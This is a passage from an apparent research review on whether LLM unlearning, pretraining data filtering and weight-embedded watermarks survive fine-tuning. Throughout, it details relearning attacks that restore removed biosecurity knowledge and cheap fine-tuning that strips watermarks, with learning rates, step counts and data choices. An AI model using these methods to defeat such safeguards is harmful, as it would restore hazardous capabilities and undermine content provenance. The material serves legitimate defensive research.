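Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition of erasure. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and the developer unlearns this fact. Now imagine that the true date had been 1949 and the developer had done everything else in the same way. If unlearning erases the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which date was true. In symbols,

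I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the unlearned model's weights and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger use an attack to estimate it:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them into five groups of 157.
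2. Unlearn all five groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on four of the groups, called T.
4. Test the model on the remaining group, called V.

The attack never uses the facts in V, because if it did, a higher score might only show that fine-tuning had retaught them. Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if training on T brings back the answers to V, they must still have been in the weights. Training on T can expose them because it reverses a general tendency to answer such questions badly. As a check, Deeb and Roger trained a model on some randomly generated birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. It never scored above 31.2%, which is not far from guessing.

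The experiments covered three kinds of knowledge that Llama 3 8B had acquired in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each was unlearned with gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, at strengths that reduced the retain-set score by no more than 5%. After the attack, every unlearned model's score on V was at least 88% of the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the retain-set score to 25%, the attack recovered most of the forgotten years.

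The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the scores include correct guesses. If the original model scored 65% on a test with four options, 88% of that would be 57%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered 32 of the 40 percentage points above chance, or 80%, which would still mean that most of the knowledge survived unlearning.

The results were different when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on a set of random birthdays and then unlearned them. RMU again failed, but after unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model recovered less than 35% of its original score. Guessing alone would recover about 25% if the original model knew nearly every birthday, so these two methods may have erased most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy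 to reverse. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

To test whether their attack could find knowledge known to be there, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy dropped from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on T quickly raised it to 83%. A high score on V therefore shows that the knowledge survived. But the attack could still miss knowledge that an unlearning method had hidden in a different way for each fact, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

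### Step counts and learning rates

In the 2026 paper that distinguishes the safety regime from the security regime, Rosati and colleagues compared how quickly unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct regained biosecurity knowledge. They fine-tuned each model at up to five learning rates, with three random seeds, and counted the steps until its WMDP-Bio score passed 60%. The table shows the average counts for five of the nine methods. "No" means that the model had not passed 60% after 510 steps, with its final score in brackets. ELM steers the model towards harmless text whenever it would otherwise produce forget-set material.

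| Method | Score before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | No (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | No (50.6%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | No (44.4%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | No (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

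All nine methods failed at some learning rate, usually within 20 to 130 steps. A data-filtered model also failed, though it was among the slowest to pass 60%.

Testing TAR at a single learning rate can be misleading. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised its score by less than two percentage points in 510 steps, and a researcher who tested only that rate might have concluded that TAR worked. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the score passed 60% after 126 steps.

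The slowest attack, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, may have failed simply because it ended too soon. Rosati and colleagues used AdamW, a standard training algorithm that moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can travel. For TAR, this product is 0.00063 at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.00061 at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.00066 at 10⁻⁵, but only 0.00051 after 510 steps at 10⁻⁶. A very high learning rate can also give a misleading result, because it may ruin the model before the knowledge returns.

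The number of steps also varies with the random seed. The average for gradient difference is 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248, which is consistent with two runs that took about 80 steps and one that reached the limit of 510.

The untreated model began at 48.2% and also needed training to pass 60%, so the number of steps each defence added is a better measure of its effect than the total in the table. At the highest learning rate, RMU added 13 steps and TAR added 56. TAR was clearly more resistant, but the extra training would cost an attacker almost nothing. Unlike Deeb and Roger's test, these counts can't show how much of the score came from surviving knowledge and how much from new learning.

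### Return through harmless training

An attacker may not need hazardous text to restore unlearned knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that fine-tuning on public medical articles could lead an unlearned model to output harmful knowledge about bioweapons. Fine-tuning on general information about the Harry Potter books likewise made a model reproduce passages it was supposed to have forgotten. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on even less relevant material, the ordinary Wikipedia articles in Wikitext. After 200 steps with eight examples each, the RMU and ELM models had regained the original model's WMDP-Bio score. Unlearning can therefore also fail without an attacker, for example if a medical publisher fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own articles and unknowingly restores the hazardous knowledge.

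One explanation is that training on text about a related topic restores the unlearned knowledge. Results from BLUR, a benchmark for this kind of relearning, seemed to confirm this, since models recovered most after training on the most closely related text. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so models took more training steps in one pass through the larger ones. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for every dataset and compared the highest scores, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. However, the scores measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so they may have risen partly because a damaged model became fluent again.

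Yoon and colleagues then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. They used a TOFU model that had unlearned ten fictitious authors and counted how often it gave their full names correctly. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the test. The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences as

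Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. On average, similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors never brought the names back, even after many steps, but fine-tuning on questions about other authors' names restored them within a few. This fits a weakness of gradient ascent that Ren and colleagues describe. Gradient ascent increases the error on every token of a forget-set sentence, including harmless phrases such as "The author of". The model learns to do badly on a whole type of sentence, and fine-tuning on similar sentences reverses this.

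Yoon and colleagues suggest creating many paraphrases of the forget set before unlearning. In their experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data then restored less of the unlearned knowledge, and unlearning was faster. This may help developers who worry about accidental recovery, but much of the evidence comes from TOFU, whose facts are probably easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining. An attacker can also fine-tune on hazardous text rather than harmless data.

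### Changing the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause of this fragility in the model's activations, which form a vector with thousands of dimensions at each layer. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations for forget-set text. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to minor components were more likely to last.

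Their theory estimates the share of the change in component k that an attacker reverses in T steps:

R_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along that component and c is a positive constant. If c σ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant component, the attacker reverses 99% of the change after 50 steps. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the same 50 steps reverse only 5%, and reaching 99% would take about 5,000 steps. Xiao and colleagues also argue that training signals along minor components differ from one example to the next and largely cancel out, so extra steps may not help. The theory assumes that the model is approximately linear and that the attacker's data varies along the same main directions as the forget set.

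Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h · v_k) v_k

The sum covers the average direction of the activations and the largest principal components. Training then acts mainly on the minor components. Developers can add MCU to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of some layers as different as possible from the originals. They can also combine MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the training gradients.

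Xiao and colleagues tested these combinations on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's attack, fine-tuning on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. These are the WMDP-Bio scores:

| Method | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
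| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The best combination ended close to the guessing score, while the untreated model scored 64.0%. It also kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge, with MMLU falling from 65.1% before unlearning to 64.5%. This result is much stronger than any in Deeb and Roger's tests of pretrained knowledge. However, MCU alone barely helped either base method. Most of the improvement to MLP Breaking came from CIR, which cut the score after the attack by 29 percentage points. Adding MCU cut it by another three.

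MCU's own contribution also depends on how many components it removes. With two removed instead of eight, the score after the attack was 36.7%, worse than without MCU. With 32 removed, it was 24.2%. These results can't be compared directly with Rosati and colleagues' step counts, because the two groups used different questions and the untreated model scored 64% in one study and 48% in the other. TAR's results also looked good until other researchers varied the attack, so MCU and CIR need to be tested against varied attacks too.

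### Reapplying the unlearning

McKinney and colleagues take a different approach with K-FADE, which aims to remove knowledge with few side effects and makes no claim to resist attackers. It estimates how much a small change δ in the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ

G is a very large matrix, which K-FADE approximates, that shows how sensitive those outputs are to each combination of weight changes. K-FADE then moves the weights in the direction

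δ ∝ G⁻¹ ∇L_forget

where ∇L_forget is the gradient of the error on the forget set. Multiplying by G⁻¹ favours changes that affect the forget set a lot and the retain set very little. On Zephyr-7B, K-FADE lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 64.3% to 30.1% and the MMLU score from 58.4% to 57.2%. It changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions only about half as much as RMU did.

K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikitext better than RMU and ELM, but nearly all of the lost WMDP-Bio score returned after 200 steps on related biology papers. The researchers then tried adding the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned weights:

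θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

This lowered the score again, even for models fine-tuned on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's update worked better than RMU's or ELM's. Applying the update takes one addition per weight, so a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could do it after every job with little compute.

A developer who has released the weights can't make users add the unlearning update back after fine-tuning. The developer could publish the update for well-meaning users to add themselves, but anyone could then subtract it from the released weights and restore the original model exactly, without any training.

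## Models trained without the hazardous text

Unlearning starts with a model that was trained on the hazardous text. A developer can instead remove that text before pretraining, which leaves nothing to unlearn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions of the same text. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so they used a little of the filtered text twice to make up for what they had removed.

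### The filter

The filter has up to two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. To build the blocklist, the researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects related to bioweapons, then dropped those that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The second stage is a small neural-network classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that checks the flagged documents and clears some of them for training.

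The strong filter uses the blocklist alone and discards every document it flags. It removed 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the main training phase and 9.4% of those in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text and more examples of instructions. The weak filter adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. Running both the blocklist and the classifier on all the data would have added only 0.83% to the training compute.

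The blocklist also removes a lot of harmless biology text. On a set of labelled documents, it flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

### Scores before any attack

Always choosing the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions, almost a third, correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. The robust version leaves out those 405 questions. In the cloze version, software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the other options, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

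| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust version | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze version, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. Its 39.9% on the full WMDP-Bio test is partly due to easily guessed questions, 49% of which it answered correctly. Filtering had little effect on general ability, although these were modest models; Llama 3.1 8B scores 72% on the same test.

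### The fine-tuning attack

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio forget set, a collection of 24,453 papers that includes some of the papers the test questions were based on. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Two attacks changed all of the weights and two used LoRA.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which an earlier study had found to be the most tamper-resistant of the defences it tested. Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters to shift the model's activations for hazardous text to right angles with their original direction. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking,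 much as it had undone RMU and ELM in McKinney and colleagues' experiments, but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 GPU-hours on slightly older chips, so the attack used roughly 0.2% as much chip time. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than chip time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. However, the papers in the forget set came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. The cost of data will deter attackers most when the dangerous knowledge is unpublished or hard to find.

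### Why absence outlasts suppression

Suppose a hazardous subject consists of 1,000 unrelated facts. As Deeb and Roger's attack showed, fine-tuning an unlearned model on 50 of them can bring back most of the other 950, because it reverses a general tendency to answer badly. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the same 50 facts teaches it only those 50. An attacker who wants the other 950 has to find them and train the model on those too.

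As a rough approximation, for a subject with N facts:

cost of undoing suppression ≈ a

cost of undoing absence ≈ b × N

Here a is the effort needed to reverse the general tendency, and b is the effort needed to find and teach one fact. Only the total effort spent on facts grows with the size of the subject.

A perfect filter would also satisfy Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure, because the weights can't reveal a fact that had no influence on training.

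Filtering out hazardous text helps the defender less in real subjects. Facts in biology are connected, so a model with broad general training can infer some of the missing ones and will learn others quickly. Filters also miss some documents. For both reasons, the attacker has to supply less.

### The re-test

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their 2026 comparison of unlearning methods. The model started at 41% on WMDP-Bio and passed 60% after an average of 126 steps at the highest learning rate. This experiment differed from the earlier one in almost every respect, which may explain why their results appear to contradict each other.

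| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24,453 scientific papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions |
| Test | Robust and cloze versions | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions |
| Score before attack (strong filter) | 35% and 24% | 41% |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Examples per step | 16 | 6 |
| Length of attack | Up to 10,000 steps | Up to 510 steps |

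The starting score of 41% is consistent with the 39.9% that O'Brien and colleagues measured on the full test. The training data probably matters most. At six questions per step, 126 steps cover 756 questions, less than one pass through the training set. These questions have the same authors, subjects and format as the test, so they can teach a model to do well on it far more efficiently than scientific papers can.

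Some of that improvement may not be knowledge of biology at all. About 32% of WMDP-Bio questions are the ones that other models could answer without reading them. If fine-tuning taught the filtered model to get all of these right, and its score on the rest stayed at 35%, its total would be

0.32 × 100% + 0.68 × 35% ≈ 56%

Learning to guess could therefore explain much of the rise from 41% to 62%, the average score when the attacks stopped, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Testing the fine-tuned model on the robust and cloze versions would help to separate guessing from other causes.

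General practice with multiple-choice questions does not seem to be enough. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 questions from other subjects, its score on the robust version rose by only two percentage points. But that version leaves out the easily guessed questions, so the experiment could not show whether practice helps with those.

The 60% pass mark is also higher than the unfiltered model's score of 52.8% on the full test before any fine-tuning, so a filtered model that passes has more than recovered what the filter removed. To find out how many extra steps the filter made necessary to reach the pass mark, researchers would need to give the unfiltered version the same training. The re-test instead used Llama-3.1-8B as its untreated model, which had a different architecture and much more pretraining.

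In both studies, filtering was the most resistant of the methods compared at normal settings. At the highest learning rate in the re-test, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as TAR, the last of the nine other defences to fail. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, all nine failed, but the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps. In the same paper, Rosati and colleagues propose SpecDef, a newer defence that makes the model break down during training.

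The re-test shows that the 10,000-step figure for the filtered model applies only to attacks with one kind of text and one learning rate. About 750 well-chosen questions were enough to undo the effect of filtering, as measured by the full WMDP-Bio test.

### Knowledge in the prompt and habits in the weights

A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text, whatever its source. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

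How much filtering helps depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone who can find the right paper with a search tool can also read it without the model's help. A capable model might still explain the paper or combine it with others, and filtering doesn't prevent that.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, whereas unlearning can start from a finished model. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after releasing the model can't close it without training a replacement, and the old weights remain available. By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered harmful material from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

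Filtering may not work for dispositions such as refusal. O'Brien and colleagues examined two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly safer on average. It was considerably easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

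The researchers suggest that this is because compliance requires no rare information. A particular fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without them can't state it. But millions of harmless documents can teach a model to follow instructions, and following harmful ones takes the same skill. This fits how easily refusals disappear, since a model can learn to comply from ten examples, too few to teach it a science. However, the evidence on filtering for dispositions comes from small models, and the explanation is still a hypothesis.

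### Making room for the filter's mistakes

Hazardous documents that slip through a filter train the model like any others. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this with knowledge localisation, which confines a subject to a small set of weights that the developer later deletes. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), divides the weights into θ_forget, reserved for the unwanted subject, and θ_retain, which holds everything else. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

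1. Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject changes only θ_forget.
2. Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through the model with θ_forget set to zero, so the model learns to manage without those weights.
3. All remaining text can change every weight.

After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero permanently. Mislabelled documents fall into the third group, but they do less damage than they would in an ordinary model. Once θ_forget has begun to specialise in the unwanted subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those weights, even when the text is unlabelled.

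Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The share that leaked through was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering would have left all 144 million in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

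In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each version on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained under a stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed 92 million. SGTM also needed 92 million, so it resisted relearning no better than the stricter filter. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects while removing more biology, but took about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

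Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Undoing strict filtering therefore took two-thirds as much biology text as the filter had labelled, as one would expect if the attacker had to supply the missing knowledge.

### Finer filters and suppression during pretraining

Useful documents often contain hazardous passages, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. In one version, the model reads the unwanted tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces them. They removed medical content as a harmless stand-in for hazardous content, then fine-tuned the models on PubMed papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, compared with undoing the unlearning method RMU, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens, undoing the first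 version of token filtering took 3 times as many, and undoing the placeholder version took 13 times as many.

Developers can also train against the unwanted subject while the model is still learning everything else. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents full of false biology to the final training phase, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and saved the most medical quarter of what they removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on this saved text, at three or five times the current learning rate, depending on the model's size.

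They then counted how many tokens of PubMed text each model needed before it predicted other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
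| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

DETER made filtering 3 times harder to undo in the smaller model and 20 times harder in the larger one. Gradient ascent is easy to reverse when applied after pretraining, but it apparently lasts longer when the model has to develop its other abilities around it. However, in one test, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the running averages of past gradients that training software keeps. The model then seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, but nearly all of this additional forgetting disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

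Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data. The 0.10 million tokens needed for document filtering is about the length of a novel, whereas Shilov and colleagues needed tens of millions on a smaller model. One book's worth of papers can't contain all the medicine that the filter removed, so it's more likely that the model mainly learned the style of PubMed papers. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and was probably not very good at predicting such papers either, so its performance was easy to match. In the Wikipedia experiment, the training and test articles came from the same source, which left less to gain from learning a new style.

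Larger models may also be quicker to learn what a filter withheld. Glarou and Jaggi's larger model needed slightly less text to undo document filtering than their smaller one, despite having nine times as many parameters and about nine times as much pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that bigger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to pretraining compute, although RMU's resistance fell faster as models grew. DETER's advantage grew with model size, but the tested range ended at about one billion parameters, and the paper does not claim that the trend extends to larger models or to truly hazardous knowledge.

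## Text watermarks written into Llama 2's weights

Developers use filtering and unlearning to keep knowledge out of a model, but they want a watermark to stay in the model while other people train it on ordinary text. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from experiments on Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Its original, unwatermarked weights are public, so nobody needs to remove a watermark from it. The experiments use it as a stand-in for a new model whose developer adds the watermark before release.

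### The green list

To produce a token, a language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software converts the logits to probabilities and draws one token at random. The green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the logits just before the draw:

1. The software feeds the secret key and the previous token into a random-number generator, which assigns a fraction γ of the vocabulary to a green list and the rest to a red list.
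2. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
3. It converts the new logits to probabilities and draws a token.

Researchers often set γ to 0.25 and δ to 2. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's weight in the draw by e² ≈ 7.4. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25% before the boost, they now have

(0.25 × 7.4) / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) ≈ 71%

The boost has much less effect when the next word is nearly certain. If a red token had a probability of 99% and green tokens shared the remaining 1%, the red token would still have 93% after the boost. Predictable text, such as computer code, therefore carries a weaker mark.

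Anyone with the key can regenerate the lists and count the green tokens in a text. For a text of T tokens, g of them green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the average for unmarked text. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of √37.5 ≈ 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens has z = 30 / 6.1 ≈ 4.9. About two in a million unmarked texts of this length would reach that count.

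The key holder also has to choose a threshold. Flagging every 200-token text with at least 61 green tokens would wrongly flag a little under 5% of unmarked texts, and raising the threshold to about 65 would reduce this to roughly 1%. Researchers fix one of these false-positive rates and report the share of marked texts that the detector catches.

A sampling-time watermark is not in the weights, so anyone who downloads an open model can remove it just by leaving out steps 1 and 2. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that standard software for running models may not include the watermark, so many users would leave it out without knowing it.

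### Training the mark into the weights

Gu and colleagues' solution is to train the model until its own probabilities include the boost. They start with two copies of Llama-2-7B. The teacher stays fixed and uses the green-list software. The student learns to match the teacher's boosted probabilities without the software, by minimising

L = Σ KL(teacher's boosted probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

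over every position in a collection of web text. Afterwards, ordinary sampling from the student produces text with too many green tokens, and the original detector works unchanged. Training took 5,000 steps of 64 × 512 tokens, or 164 million tokens in all, and about 24 GPU-hours. A student can also learn the mark from text that the teacher has generated, which is how watermarks can pass into other people's models, as *TextSeal* (2026) confirmed.

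The student had to learn a separate green list for every possible previous token, and learned them only partly. The p-value of a text is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. For a typical 200-token text, it was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with the teacher's software and 7 × 10⁻⁹ with the student, which is still far lower than detection requires. When the list depended on the previous two tokens, the student's typical p-value was 0.1, and five times as much training lowered it only to 0.012. A single green list for all contexts is much easier to learn, but easier for outsiders to work out from the model's text.

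The watermark reduced the quality of the text. Gu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a larger model predicts the text badly. Perplexity was 11.8 for the original model, 16.5 with the watermarking software and 17.6 for the student, so most of the increase came from the green list itself. The watermark disappeared when they fine-tuned the student on ordinary web text, a weakness researchers have studied since.

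### Adding keyed noise instead

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, write a watermark into the weights without any training. They choose one weight matrix in one layer and add a small random number to each entry:

θ′ = θ + ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The noise ξ is the secret key, and σ sets its size. To test a text y, the owner computes the gradient of log p(y), which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more likely. The test statistic measures how well this direction agrees with the noise:

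ψ = ξ · ∇log p(y) / (σ ‖∇log p(y)‖)

When ξ is small, adding it to the weights changes log p(y) by about ξ · ∇log p(y). This makes the marked model more likely to write texts for which the product is positive, so ψ tends to be positive for its texts. Text from a person or another model doesn't depend on ξ, so its ψ follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.64 only 5% of the time. This holds whatever the text is like, so the owner knows the exact false-positive rate. Block and colleagues consider this essential where a false alarm could lead to an accusation of cheating.

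The noise did little harm to the models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.1% on a set of school mathematics problems with the watermark and 63.0% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Detection takes more computation than counting green tokens, because the owner has to run the text through the model and compute a gradient. Detection was also less reliable for Phi-3.5-Mini, which produces more predictable text.

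*OpenStamp* combines a keyed change to the weights with green lists. The last matrix in a language model, U, converts the vector h computed by the earlier layers into logits, Uh. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, which adds ΔWh to the logits. ΔW roughly sorts contexts by meaning into a fixed number of groups and boosts a different green list for each. The detector checks whether the text is more probable under the marked model than under the original one. Unlike GaussMark's test, this one gives no exact false-positive rate, because typical scores for unmarked text depend on who or what wrote it. The original weights also have to stay private, since anyone with both versions could recover ΔW by subtraction.

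### What common changes did to Llama 2

Gloaguen and colleagues put several watermarks into Llama-2-7B, changed the weights in ways that users of open models commonly do, and had each altered model continue 100 news articles. The table shows the share of 200-token texts in which the detector found the watermark, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the weights | Trained-in green list | GaussMark |
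|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4 format) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT method) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Half-and-half merge with the original | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| LoRA on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.99 | 0.96 |
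| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Each figure is based on only 100 texts, so differences of up to ten percentage points may be due to chance. An unmarked model would score about 0.05. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that a 5% false-positive rate is too high for most practical uses, but they chose it because the marks are too weak for a stricter test.

Nearly all the schemes tested survived quantization and pruning. People who quantize or prune a model try to keep its outputs the same, and the watermark is part of those outputs.

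Full fine-tuning on general web text was the most damaging. Five hundred steps used 8.2 million tokens, a twentieth of what Gu and colleagues used to train the green-list watermark into the model. At the speed of their training, this would take a little over one GPU-hour and cost a few dollars. The text didn't get worse as measured by perplexity, which Gloaguen and colleagues found fell from 6.6 to 5.7 for the green-list model. A spammer who knew nothing about the watermark could therefore remove most of it by ordinary training.

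The table's figure of 0.99 for LoRA training on mathematics was measured on news articles. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained the models on mathematics and then tested their answers to mathematics questions, none of the watermarks lasted. A company that fine-tunes a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics and rarely to write news articles, so the second test is closer to how the model would be used.

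OpenStamp's developers found the same pattern with the Alpaca instructions, the harmless dataset that had weakened refusals. They fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B on it and measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate. On news text, the detectors still caught 95% of texts from the green-list model, 78% from the GaussMark model and 100% from the OpenStamp model. On answers to instructions, they caught 9%, 30% and 70%, respectively. For a fourth scheme, which adds a fixed secret bias to each token's logit, they caught 71% of the answers.

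These results matter for companies that plan to meet the EU's marking duty with a watermark already in the model they build on, as the voluntary code of practice allows. If such a company fine-tunes the model for its own subject, the watermark may be weakest in the text the company has to label.

### Why ordinary text wears the mark away

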